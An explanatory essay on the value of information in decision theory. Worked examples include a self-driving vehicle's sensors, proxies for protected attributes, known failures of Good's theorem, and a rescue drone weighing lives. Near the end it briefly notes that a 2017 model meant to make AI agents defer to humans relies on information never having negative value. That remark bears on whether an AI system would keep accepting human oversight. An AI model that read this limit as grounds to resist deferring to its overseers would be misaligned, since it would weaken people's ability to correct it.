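# When more sensor data does not improve an AI agent's morally loaded decisions

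## When is an observation worth nothing to a decision?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information and acts on it. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use them for choices that affect people's safety, health and money, such as when a car should brake, which patient to treat first, and who gets a loan. Engineers can usually give an agent more information about the people concerned by adding a camera, letting it read more of a patient's file, or adding facts to the prompt (the text a language model receives before it answers).

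In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the standard measure of how much additional data helps a decision is the value of information. It depends on whether the data could change the choice, so it is often exactly zero, even for data that improves the agent's predictions. Data with zero value can still do harm if a flawed agent acts on it. If the data concerns people, the agent may treat two of them differently for no good reason.

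### A vehicle and a shape in the road

A self-driving vehicle rounds a bend and detects a shape in its lane. The shape is either a person or something harmless, such as an empty cardboard box. These two possibilities are the states, which are ways the world might be that the agent does not control and is unsure about. The vehicle has two actions, braking and driving on.

It also needs a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that includes the moral weights the agent is meant to apply. Suppose braking has a utility of −1, for the delay and the jolt to the passengers, hitting a person has a utility of −100, and driving over a box has a utility of 0. Braking always prevents the collision. A ratio of 100 to 1 is far too low for a human life, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

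If the probability that a person is present is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p and braking has a loss of 1. The two are equal at p = 0.01. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which two actions are equally good, and crossing it changes the best action. Other fields have the same rule under other names. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains that a user does best to take precautions once the probability of bad weather exceeds the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer described a "therapeutic threshold" in 1975, the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating.

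An observation is anything the agent learns before acting, whether from a sensor, a file or a prompt. The vehicle's prior is the probability it assigns to a person before the observation, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards.

Some of what a vehicle could observe is about the person rather than the road. A protected attribute is a personal feature, such as race, sex or age, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. A model that uses a pedestrian's estimated age as an input is attribute-aware with respect to age, and a model without that input is attribute-blind. An attribute-blind model may still pick up the attribute through proxies, which are other observations correlated with it. Height is a proxy for age, and clothing is often a proxy for sex or religion. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the average of their group because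 individual information is missing. A vehicle does this when it cannot measure how fast someone walks and so assumes the average pace for people who look about that old.

### The value of information, and why it is never negative

The usual reference for the measure is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of a 2022 MIT Press textbook on decision-making algorithms, defines it as the gain in expected utility from observing one more variable. For a single observation O with possible reports o, it is

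VOI(O) = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a)

where P(o) is the probability of receiving report o, EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a once that report is in, and EU(a) is its expected utility without any report. To compute it, find the best action after each possible report, average the expected utilities of those actions according to how likely each report is, and subtract what the best uninformed action would achieve.

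For an ideal agent this quantity cannot fall below zero. The proof best known to philosophers is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, in answer to a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. On one view of probability, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's identity and its chance given everything known about the race are both correct, so it is unclear why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

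"Ideal" here means that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The observation must also be free, and making it must not alter the situation. The theorem can fail when these conditions don't hold, and Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that it can also fail when the agent merely doubts that it will update correctly. Under these conditions, the proof takes three steps.

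1. Let a* be the best action without the observation. After any report o, a* is still available, so the best action after o is at least as good: maxₐ EU(a | o) ≥ EU(a* | o).
2. Multiply both sides by P(o) and add over all the reports: Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ EU(a | o) ≥ Σₒ P(o) · EU(a* | o).
3. The right-hand side is just EU(a*), because the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to the prior. Subtracting EU(a*) from both sides leaves VOI(O) ≥ 0.

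Good's own algebra compares a sum of maxima with the maximum of a sum. As Skyrms points out, the formulas for the informed and the uninformed choice differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. An informed agent can choose a different action for each report instead of one action for all of them, and this extra freedom can't reduce the best average it can achieve.

None of this guarantees a better result in every case. A gambler can lose money because of learning something true but misleading. Neth claims only that learning cannot make an ideal agent *foreseeably* worse off.

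The same proof shows that the value is zero if and only if one action is best after every possible report. If the value is zero, the inequality in the first step must be an equality for every report that could occur, so a* is still a best action after each of them. Conversely, if one action is best after every possible report, an uninformed agent can choose it and do as well as an informed one. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove this in general form in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define a "confidence set" around the prior, the set of beliefs at which every action that was best beforehand is still best, and show that information has no value exactly when the posterior is certain to stay inside it. For the vehicle, with any prior above 0.01, the confidence set runs from 0.01 to 1.

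According to Torsell's summary of Good's proof, the gain from an observation is strictly positive unless the set of best actions is identical after every outcome. This is slightly too strong, because actions can tie. Suppose the probability of a person is exactly 0.01 after one report, where braking and driving on are equally good, and 0.6 after the other, where only braking is best. The sets of best actions differ, but braking is in both, so the vehicle can brake either way and gains nothing from the observation.

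### Three sensors

At a busy crossing, three shapes in ten turn out to be people, so the prior probability of a person is 0.30. The vehicle's heat sensor reports either cool or warm. A cool report lowers the probability to 0.15, and a warm report raises it to 0.60. The posteriors, weighted by how often each report occurs, must average to 0.30, so the sensor reports cool two times out of three.

The heat sensor makes the vehicle's forecasts more accurate but has no value for this decision, because the vehicle brakes whether the report is warm or cool, as it would with no sensor. The sensor reads warm for two-thirds of people and only 19% of other shapes, which reduces the expected Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) by about a fifth, from 0.21 to 0.165. But even after a cool report, driving on has an expected loss of 15, compared with 1 for braking.

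On a motorway, the prior probability that a shape is a person is 0.012. Without further data, driving on has an expected loss of 1.2, so the vehicle brakes, at a loss of 1. Suppose it then gets a radar. A weak echo, which comes 83% of the time, lowers the probability to 0.004, and the vehicle drives on at an expected loss of 0.4. A strong echo raises the probability to 0.05, and the vehicle brakes as before. The radar therefore halves the overall expected loss, from 1 to about 0.50, but improves the Brier score, a measure of predictive accuracy, by less than 3%. An engineer who ranked the two installations by predictive gain would put them in the wrong order.

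The last sensor reports whether the shape is dark or bright, which for a person means the colour of their clothes. If that colour is independent of everything that affects harm, including whether the shape is a person, how well the brakes work and how badly a collision would injure someone, then no report from the sensor changes any probability in the calculation, and the observation's value is zero.

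| Sensor | Prior | Posteriors | Best action after each | Expected cost without and with | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.60 | brake; brake | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Radar | 0.012 | 0.004 or 0.05 | drive on; brake | 1 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clothing colour | any | same as prior | same as before | no change | 0 |

The heat sensor and the colour sensor are both worth zero, but the heat sensor is worth zero only because of where the vehicle uses it. On the motorway, where the prior is 0.012, a cool reading from the same sensor lowers the probability to about 0.005, which is below the threshold, so the sensor is worth about 0.40. The radar would be worth nothing at the crossing. Assuming independence, the colour sensor is worth nothing at any prior, provided the utility function doesn't depend on colour either.

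Skyrms draws a graph that shows this pattern. In the vehicle's case, the expected cost of the best action rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability of a person goes from 0 to 0.01, and stays at 1 above that. An observation replaces one point on this graph with two, one on each side of it. If both lie on the flat part, so does their average, and the observation is worth nothing. If they lie on opposite sides of the bend, the line joining them runs below the graph, and the gap at the prior is the value of the observation. For priors above 0.01, the value is 100 times the average amount by which the posterior falls below 0.01. How far the posterior rises above 0.01 after other reports does not affect the value.

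Diagnostic tests follow the same pattern. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, they are useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two further thresholds, introduced by Pauker and Kassirer. Below the "testing threshold" the doctor should rule the disease out without testing, and above the "test-treatment threshold" the doctor should start treatment without testing. For the vehicle's radar, if it is free, the corresponding limits are priors of about 0.0023 and 0.030. Below the lower limit even a strong echo cannot justify braking, and above the upper limit even a weak echo cannot justify driving on. The radar's value is highest, about 0.55, at a prior of exactly 0.01, which agrees with De Lara and Gossner's general finding that information is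 most valuable when it breaks a tie between actions.

An observation can change the best action and still be worth little. One exercise in *Simple Decisions* concerns a whining puppy that is hungry with probability 0.78. You can ask whether someone has already fed it. A "yes" lowers the probability to 0.3 and switches the best action from feeding to not feeding. Yet the value of asking is only 0.016, because the answer is "yes" one time in five and, at 0.3, the two actions are nearly equally good.

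### What a value of zero depends on

Whether the radar is useful depends as much on the moral weights as on the sensor. Without the radar, the vehicle on the motorway always brakes and never hits anyone. With it, over a thousand encounters, the vehicle skips about 826 unnecessary or nearly unnecessary stops and hits about three people. If hitting a person is counted as 100 times as bad as a hard stop, that is a good trade, though few people would accept it. If it is counted as at least 250 times as bad, the threshold for braking is 0.004 or lower, the vehicle should brake even after a weak echo, and the radar has no value on that road. Two engineers who agree on every fact about the radar can therefore disagree about whether it is useful, because they weigh a life against hard stops differently. There is much less room for dispute about the heat sensor, which could change the best action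 at the crossing only if hitting a person were less than seven times as bad as a stop.

An observation's value also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the vehicle can also brake gently, with a loss of 0.2, and that gentle braking prevents 98% of collisions. At the crossing, gentle braking is now the best action without a heat reading, with an expected loss of 0.8. It is still best after a cool reading, but after a warm reading the vehicle should brake hard. Adding gentle braking therefore raises the heat sensor's value to about 0.13. Designers who test an input with only two available actions can miss its value to an agent that also has intermediate options.

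Observations that are worth nothing singly can also have value together. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing takes several heat readings with independent errors. Four cool readings in a row lower the probability of a person from 0.30 to about 0.012, which is still above the threshold, so four readings are worth nothing, just as one is. Five cool readings lower it to about 0.005, and the set of five is worth about 0.12. A designer who tried the readings one at a time, keeping each only if it added value, would stop at the first. *Simple Decisions* warns more generally that choosing observations greedily, always taking the one with the highest immediate value, is a rule of thumb and may miss the best sequence.

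A perfect detector at the crossing would let the vehicle brake only for people, at an expected loss of 0.30, so perfect information is worth 0.70 there. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a noisy sensor of the same variable could be worth. It also stresses that the value of information depends on what else the agent observes. In its example, someone may have tampered with a fire alarm, and the agent decides first whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire service. In the original version, the best policy is to check for smoke when there is a report. Learning about tampering in time for the call is worth 1.3, and learning about it before the smoke check is worth 1.7. But once the agent knows about tampering at both points, removing the report from the inputs to the smoke check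 does not reduce the best policy's expected utility.

For the colour sensor, this means that colour has to be independent of whether the shape is a person, given everything else the vehicle observes. If a camera often fails to recognise people in dark clothes, a "no person" result is less reliable for a dark shape than for a bright one. Colour then helps the vehicle interpret the camera's output, even if dark and bright shapes are equally likely to be people.

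### Comparing sensors across all decisions

The value of a sensor depends on the prior, the weights and the available actions, but the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one sensor is better than another regardless of these. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses you can achieve with the second you can also achieve with the first. (An "experiment" is any procedure whose result depends on the state, so a sensor reading qualifies.) Blackwell also gave a condition that doesn't refer to decisions. One experiment is sufficient for another if someone with only the first's results can reproduce the second's by adding random noise, usually called "garbling".

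Blackwell showed in 1951 that an experiment that is sufficient for another is also more informative, and proved the converse for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with proving that the two conditions are equivalent for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

The two sensors from the crossing and the motorway are comparable in this way. The radar gives a strong echo for 72% of people and 17% of other shapes, which beats the heat sensor's 67% and 19% on both counts. Someone with only the radar could imitate the heat sensor by randomly relabelling about one in ten of the strong echoes as cool and one in twenty of the weak ones as warm. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, such garbling can only pull posteriors toward the prior. An ideal agent would therefore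 never prefer the heat sensor to the radar, whatever its goals. At the crossing, it would be indifferent between them, because both are worth zero there.

The ordering cannot rank many pairs of sensors, because each is better for some decisions. Where it can rank two sensors, De Lara and Gossner note that it does not show how much a particular agent gains from either. It does explain the common belief that more data can't hurt. A vehicle with a radar and a colour sensor can do anything that a vehicle with only a radar can do by discarding the colour reading, and the belief is correct for an agent that does discard it.

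### Prediction, best action and behaviour

An observation can change the agent's prediction, which action is best, and what the agent does. Each of these changes can happen without the others. The heat sensor at the crossing changes the prediction but not the best action. The colour sensor changes neither, but a vehicle whose software learned to drive from recorded examples might still brake less readily for dark shapes. A misresponse occurs when an agent takes a worse action because of an observation it should have used differently or ignored.

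Responding badly to a sensor can do harm even when the data are good. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing treats the heat sensor as a yes-or-no person detector and brakes only when the sensor reads warm. Two times out of three, it drives on with a 15% chance of hitting someone. Its expected loss is about 10.3, ten times what it would be with the sensor unplugged. The formula still gives the sensor a value of zero because it assumes that the vehicle takes the best action after each report.

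The same error occurs with weather forecasts. ECMWF, the European centre for medium-range forecasts, compared decisions based on its single high-resolution forecast with decisions based only on long-run climate averages. The climate averages gave better results for users whose cost of protection was either very low or very high relative to the loss. An ideal user would never do worse with the forecast than without it. But according to NOAA, someone with a single forecast can only act when the model predicts the harmful event. A person for whom a missed storm would be ruinous should often take precautions even when a storm is unlikely. ECMWF's ensemble, which runs many forecasts to estimate a probability, had greater value than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

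Users may also not know how good a forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn by trial and error whether to rely on a forecast, and finds that they gain less from it than standard theory predicts. The shortfall is greatest for forecasts of middling skill and for users with middling cost-loss ratios. This result comes from a psychological model, not from measurements of real users, but it suggests treating the textbook value of an input as what an ideal agent could gain from it rather than what a real agent will gain.

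The three effects need separate checks. Comparing the agent's forecasts with and without the observation shows its effect on prediction, which is roughly what an accuracy benchmark measures. Checking its effect on the best action also requires a utility function, to determine whether any report would move the probability across the threshold where the best action changes. Checking its effect on behaviour requires giving the agent the same case with the observation present, absent or altered, and comparing what it does. An agent can score well on the accuracy benchmark and still fail this last check.

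Suppose the vehicle at the crossing brakes for bright shapes and drives on for dark ones, and that half of all shapes are dark. Its expected loss is 15.5, and everyone it hits is wearing dark clothes. If members of one religious group wear dark clothes more often than other people, colour acts as a proxy for religion, and that group faces more of the danger even though the vehicle was never given data on religion. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different. The vehicle violates this requirement for anyone who would have worn brighter colours as a member of another group. A vehicle that always brakes at the crossing meets it automatically.

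Engineers could respond with an input restriction, which means removing, coarsening or delaying an observation so that the agent cannot act on it. Deleting the colour reading would not increase an ideal vehicle's loss, and it would reduce this vehicle's loss by 14.5 per encounter if the vehicle then braked for every shape. Deleting the radar on the motorway is a harder choice. At the weights of 1 and 100, it would increase an ideal vehicle's loss by about 0.50 each time, so the restriction helps only if the real vehicle's misuse of the radar adds more than that.

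## Can free information lead to a worse choice?

Good's theorem implies that a vehicle that always takes the best action does no worse by keeping a useless sensor, or by making any other free observation. The proof rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail. In the table, an agent errs when it departs from its own way of reasoning or choosing, so an agent designed to be more cautious than the one in Good's theorem does not err just by being cautious.

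| Good's assumption | Example of a failure | Can an agent that never errs be worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged | learning how a detective novel ends | yes |
| Looking does not change how likely the states are | a car dealer whom customers know to be well informed | yes |
| The agent has one exact probability for each event | an urn with an unknown mix of marbles | yes, under some decision rules |
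| The agent maximises expected utility | an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes | yes, if such caution is rational |
| Probabilities add up over infinitely many possibilities | a number drawn from all the whole numbers | yes, but only with infinitely many states |
| Possible reports exclude one another | a glance at a clock without marks | disputed |
| The agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule | a gambler who misreads a run of luck | no, though it may reasonably fear so |

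### When looking changes the situation

Information that costs no money still isn't free in Good's sense if learning it lowers the utility of one of the options. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine someone choosing between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk, when a friend offers to name the murderer first. The friend charges nothing, but the answer would spoil the novel.

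Some defenders of the theorem explain every apparent exception this way, arguing that if information seems to hurt, somebody has left a downside out of the payoffs. Once it is included, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and the downsides of making it. They are plainly right about the novel, but their reply is less convincing when the harm comes from how other people react.

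The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that news that reaches everyone before they buy insurance can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a flood will hit one of two farms, with equal probability, and neither farmer can prevent it. A farmer ends up with 196 coins if the farm stays dry and 4 if it floods. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of coins, so both are averse to risk. If neither knows which farm will flood, they agree to pool their coins and share them equally, so each gets 100 coins and a utility of 10. If a surveyor announces the answer before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse. One farmer then gets a utility of 14 and the other gets 2, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of 8. Both would therefore pay the surveyor not to announce it. The same news would do no harm after they had signed, and it could be valuable if they had time to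 build a flood wall.

The effect of information also depends on who knows that it has been shared. Suppose the surveyor tells only one farmer. If the neighbour suspects nothing, the informed farmer agrees to pool only when the flood is coming to his own farm. His expected utility rises to 12 and the neighbour's falls to 6. If the neighbour knows about the tip, she can infer from any offer to pool that his farm will flood, so she refuses. Both then return to an expected utility of 8, which is less than the informed farmer would get if everyone knew he had no tip.

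Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives two further cases of this kind. In George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, customers know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones, and they stay away for fear of overpaying. Warranties help, but so would making dealers as ignorant as customers. In a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne, two players who are both unsure of the state earn 2 each. If one learns the state and the other knows this, the uninformed player switches to a safe move and earns 1, while the informed player earns at most 1.5. The informed player can't avoid this loss by ignoring the information, because the other player has no reason to expect her to ignore it.

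In each of these cases, the outcome depends on what another person does, which depends on whether the agent looks. Looking therefore changes the prior, so the posteriors no longer average back to the original prior. Good's proof requires that they do. A defender of the theorem can still call the lost contract or the lost customer a hidden cost. Osborne himself held that someone deciding alone can't be worse off with more information, since she can ignore it. Wheeler calls this the received view and rejects it, using an example with a single decision-maker, fixed payoffs and nobody to react.

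### Cautious agents

The example depends on imprecise probabilities. An agent that knows very little about an event may have no good reason to assign it a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.6, and many philosophers think a set of probability functions represents its beliefs better than a single one. Wheeler describes an agent who thinks the probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent can bet 1 euro, at even odds, that Germany will win if and only if a fair coin lands heads. However good the team is, the probability of winning the bet is exactly one half, so its expected value is zero. If the agent then sees the coin land heads, the bet becomes one on Germany; if tails, one against Germany. Either way, the probability of winning can now be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

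Suppose the only alternative to the bet is to pay 50 cents, and the agent follows the gamma-maximin rule, which selects the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Before seeing the coin, the agent takes the bet. After seeing it, the bet's worst-case expected loss is 80 cents, so the agent pays the 50 cents instead. The agent can foresee that it will switch whichever way the coin lands, so it prefers not to look.

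The coin doesn't affect the match, and looking at it doesn't change any payoff, so Wheeler's answer to the general defence succeeds, but only for agents that follow a rule like gamma-maximin. Bradley and Steele work through a similar case with two urns, in which a gamma-maximin agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid learning which urn a marble will come from. They blame the rule, and their alternative excludes an option only if every probability function in the set ranks some other option above it.

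Bradley and Steele show that the permissive rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. They treat the agent's set of probability functions as a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. By Good's theorem, each member would vote to learn if that member alone controlled the later choice. Under the permissive rule, the committee might later take any member's favourite action, so no member can be sure that learning will turn out worse, and learning remains permissible. The rule can also permit refusing free evidence, or even paying to avoid it. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

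*When Ignorance Is Bliss*, a 2004 paper by Grünwald and Halpern, extends the point to information that is relevant to the prediction. They also find that in some small-sample prediction tasks, a Bayesian who starts from a deliberately uninformative prior and uses the information predicts worse than one who ignores it. An agent with very few past cases for some category of people could likewise predict worse by taking the category into account.

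Caution about outcomes has a similar effect to caution about probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses the square of the probability, which shrinks the contribution of unlikely gains. In one example, three states have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A safe gamble pays 2, 1 and 0 in those states, and a bold gamble pays −1, 4 and 0. The safe gamble scores 0.28 and the bold gamble 0.14, so the agent chooses the safe one.

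Suppose the agent can find out for free whether the third state holds. If it does, both gambles pay 0. If it doesn't, the probabilities of the other two states rise to 1/3 and 2/3, and the bold gamble now scores higher, at 1.22 against 1.11. An agent that looks will therefore choose the bold gamble whenever the choice matters. That gamble is worse by the standard the agent holds before looking, so it should refuse to look. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility would choose the bold gamble with or without the information, so the observation has zero value for it.

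Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, trace this kind of case to violations of the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which says that a preference between two gambles should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Many people violate the axiom by preferring a 10% chance of 5 million dollars to an 11% chance of 1 million, but also preferring 1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If a lottery with a hundred tickets decides the outcome, the two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay. Once these people learn that the winning ticket is not one of the 89, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them they must now be willing to take the option they had rejected.

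A defender of Good can answer that refusing free information proves these preferences are irrational. Ahmed and Salow reply that this begs the question. A little evidence can move a belief away from the truth as well as towards it, and the two sides disagree about whether the likely benefit always justifies that risk.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld looked for theories on which nobody ever pays to avoid free data. In their 2008 paper *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, the only one they could name was Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive, proper prior. "Countably additive" means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the normal way. This fails if, for example, a machine picks two whole numbers, with every number equally likely. By symmetry, the second is larger than the first with probability one half, so an agent values a bet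 that pays 1 dollar if the second is larger at 50 cents. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so an agent that sees it will be certain that the second is larger and will pay 60 cents for the same bet. The averaging step in Good's proof fails here because the posterior is always 1 while the prior is one half.

*Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) analyzes a paradox of this kind geometrically and offers a resolution. The simplest reply is that the problem needs infinitely many possibilities, and a computer with fixed memory can represent only finitely many.

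### A clock without marks

The vehicle's radar reports either a weak or a strong echo, never both. Good assumed that every observation works this way, but Ahmed and Salow doubt that perception does. They describe a clock with one hand and no marks, which Ye simplifies to four positions numbered 1 to 4. A glance lets you rule out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, you can tell that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of those are even, so you now give "even" a probability of two thirds, although the hand is at an odd number. At every position, a glance makes you favor the wrong answer in the same way. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Without looking, you take neither, but after a glance you are certain to buy the one that loses.

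Only a hand at 1 produces the evidence "4, 1 or 2", but you can't use this to work out that the hand is at 1 because, as Ahmed and Salow describe the case, you don't know exactly which evidence you have. They think it is far from obvious that people can always tell what their evidence is, as critics may insist, and they argue that if Good's theorem depends on this assumption, the theorem is no platitude. Another objection is that a glance would leave you most confident of the middle position. Ahmed and Salow find that, with suitably priced bets, the problem persists as long as each neighbouring position keeps a probability of more than a quarter.

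Ye attributes the loss to how the agent updates. When possible reports overlap, ordinary Bayesian updating isn't the best policy even for accuracy, and a rule proposed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow avoids the loss. Under Gallow's rule, the agent conditions on the fact that it is updating on a certain piece of evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. Most machines can do this easily. A radar outputs a definite value, and software can condition on the fact that the radar produced that value. These outputs are mutually exclusive, so Good's proof applies however crude the radar is.

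### Following the plan that looked best beforehand

In the clock case and the risk-weighted case, the agent's later choice differs from the plan it would have picked in advance. Ye uses this to argue that a free observation can't make an agent worse off by its own earlier standard if the agent is certain to follow whichever plan looked best at the outset. The observation only adds to the agent's possible plans, which still include doing the same thing after every report. This result holds for imprecise and risk-averse agents under most decision theories in the literature, and even for an agent that is unsure how its beliefs will change.

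Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should stick to a plan after coming to prefer something else. Engineers can sometimes avoid the question by writing the plan into the software. Ahmed and Salow recommend something similar as a replacement for Good's principle. They say you should make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you freely can, even if you don't learn the answer yourself. In their example, a gambler programs a computer to place a bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect. The best plan for the vehicle at the crossing is to brake whatever the heat sensor reads, and the sensor is harmless if the vehicle's software is certain to follow that plan.

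### Agents that may misread what they learn

An agent may fail to follow its plan, and it may know this about itself. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent can be certain of this and be wrong, or it can always update this way without being certain that it will. Neth illustrates the difference with Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning 1 dollar if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Declining is best whatever the first toss shows. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that, after seeing the first toss, she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second will have the opposite result. She would then take a bet with an expected loss of 50 cents. Seeing the first toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should choose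 not to see it.

In Neth's other example, the information is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, so after one head the probability of another is two thirds, and a modest bet on heads has an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But Ann may overreact and take a much riskier bet, with an expected loss of 2 dollars. Looking is better for her only if the probability that she overreacts is below one in seven.

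Neth proves that doubts of this kind can never raise the value of information, and that for any agent who has them, there is some possible decision in which free information has negative value. Both results assume that the errors are unrelated to which action is best. The argument could also explain why teachers grade blind, since a teacher who sees a student's name may give too much weight to an earlier A.

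Neth argues that Ann's doubt is rational even if the gambler's fallacy isn't. She has watched her friends make the mistake, and nobody can rule out a future stroke. This responds to the objection that Ann is no counterexample to a theorem about rational agents, because the fallacy is irrational. The point applies to AI agents too, since they can malfunction, and it affects some work on AI safety. Neth notes that a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, meant to ensure that AI agents always defer to humans, relies on the claim that information never has negative value.

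Ann may never commit the fallacy, in which case she would have lost nothing by looking. An engineer can measure an error rate instead of relying on self-doubt, as Ann does. The engineer also, unlike Ann, chooses what somebody else will learn. According to Neth, Good himself found in 1974 that his argument does not apply to that choice.

### What a misresponse costs

Suppose that without the observation the agent takes the best action, a*. After report o, it misresponds with probability qₒ, and each misresponse loses an expected utility of dₒ compared with the best action after that report. Suppose also that, given the report, its errors are unrelated to the true state. The agent then gets the full value of the information minus the average cost of its errors:

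Value to this agent = VOI(O) − Σₒ P(o) · qₒ · dₒ

If the observation is worth nothing to an ideal agent, VOI(O) is zero and only the second term remains. A misresponse is by definition a worse action, so every dₒ is positive. Receiving the observation therefore has negative expected value if the agent has any chance of misresponding to a report that can occur. Making the agent more reliable reduces the expected loss but can't produce a gain.

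Suppose the vehicle at the crossing wrongly drives on after 1% of the heat sensor's cool reports. Two-thirds of reports are cool, and driving on after a cool report has an expected loss of 15, compared with 1 for stopping. The sensor therefore raises the expected loss by 0.01 × 2/3 × 14, or about 0.09 per encounter. Over a thousand encounters, the vehicle makes about seven fewer stops and hits one more person than it would without the sensor.

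The radar on the motorway is worth about 0.50 to an ideal vehicle. Braking after a weak echo loses 0.6, and driving on after a strong one loses 4. If the vehicle takes the wrong action after a share q of reports, at the same rate for weak and strong echoes, its average loss from these errors is about 1.19q. It therefore still gains from the radar as long as q is below about 0.42.

That generous margin depends on the low weight the example gives to a human life. If hitting a person is 200 times as bad as a hard stop, rather than 100 times, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.10. At 240 times it is below 0.02, and at 250 the radar has no value, so any error rate above zero makes it harmful. The vehicle's decisions can become worse than they were without radar only if it drives on after strong echoes. Wrongly braking after weak echoes can at most cancel the radar's benefit, because the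 vehicle then behaves as it did without radar.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle chose correctly without the sensor. Suppose instead that, with no heat reading, it wrongly drives on at the crossing 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.58 per encounter. If the reading cuts its errors to 1% of cool reports, the sensor reduces that loss by about 0.49, even though it has no value to an ideal vehicle. An engineer therefore has to measure a particular agent's errors with and without an input to find out whether the input harms that agent.

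Errors in response to the colour sensor do more harm than errors in response to the heat sensor. Driving on after a cool reading loses 14, because a cool shape is less likely to be a person. Driving on because a shape is dark loses 29, because a dark shape is as likely to be a person as a bright one. If half of all shapes are dark and the vehicle wrongly drives on for 1% of them, the colour sensor causes an average loss of about 0.15 per encounter.

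## Which facts about people may change the right action?

Knowing the colour of a pedestrian's clothes was useless to the vehicle because neither its probabilities nor its utilities depended on colour. Hitting any person had a utility of −100. If the designers had assigned −200 to hitting a child, the threshold for braking would have been 0.005 for a child and 0.01 for an adult. A sensor that could tell children from adults would then change the best action whenever the probability of a person was between 0.005 and 0.01, even though the road and the sensor were the same. The moral theory in the utility function therefore partly determines which facts about people are worth observing. Moral theories disagree most when an agent can't help everyone.

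### A drone that can reach one of two people

A rescue drone carries one emergency kit and can reach only one of two injured people in time. One is 30 and would live another 50 years if they survived. The other is 70 and would live another 15. Whoever gets the kit survives with probability 0.6, and the other person dies. The drone doesn't know which is which.

If the utility function counts lives saved, each choice has an expected utility of 0.6 whether or not the drone knows the ages, so learning them is worth 0. If the utility function counts years of life, choosing without knowing the ages yields 0.6 × 32.5 = 19.5 expected life-years, and choosing with that knowledge yields 0.6 × 50 = 30. Learning the ages is then worth 10.5 life-years.

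That figure for the value of information is a net gain, so it does not show who bears the loss. A drone that picks at random gives each person a 0.3 chance of surviving. A drone that acts on the ages raises the younger person's chance to 0.6 and cuts the older person's to zero, so the younger gains 15 expected years of life and the older loses 4.5.

A fact can also have a low value and still decide what the drone does. If the designers count each life saved as 1 and add 0.001 for each year of life, learning the ages is worth only 0.0105. The drone still always flies to the younger person, as it would if only years counted, because the two choices save the same number of lives and any extra weight on years breaks the tie.

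Survival odds, by contrast, matter even to someone who counts only lives. Suppose that, given their injuries, one person has a 0.6 chance of surviving with the kit and the other has a 0.4 chance. A drone that can't tell who has the better odds saves 0.5 lives on average. One that can tell saves 0.6, so this observation is worth 0.1 lives.

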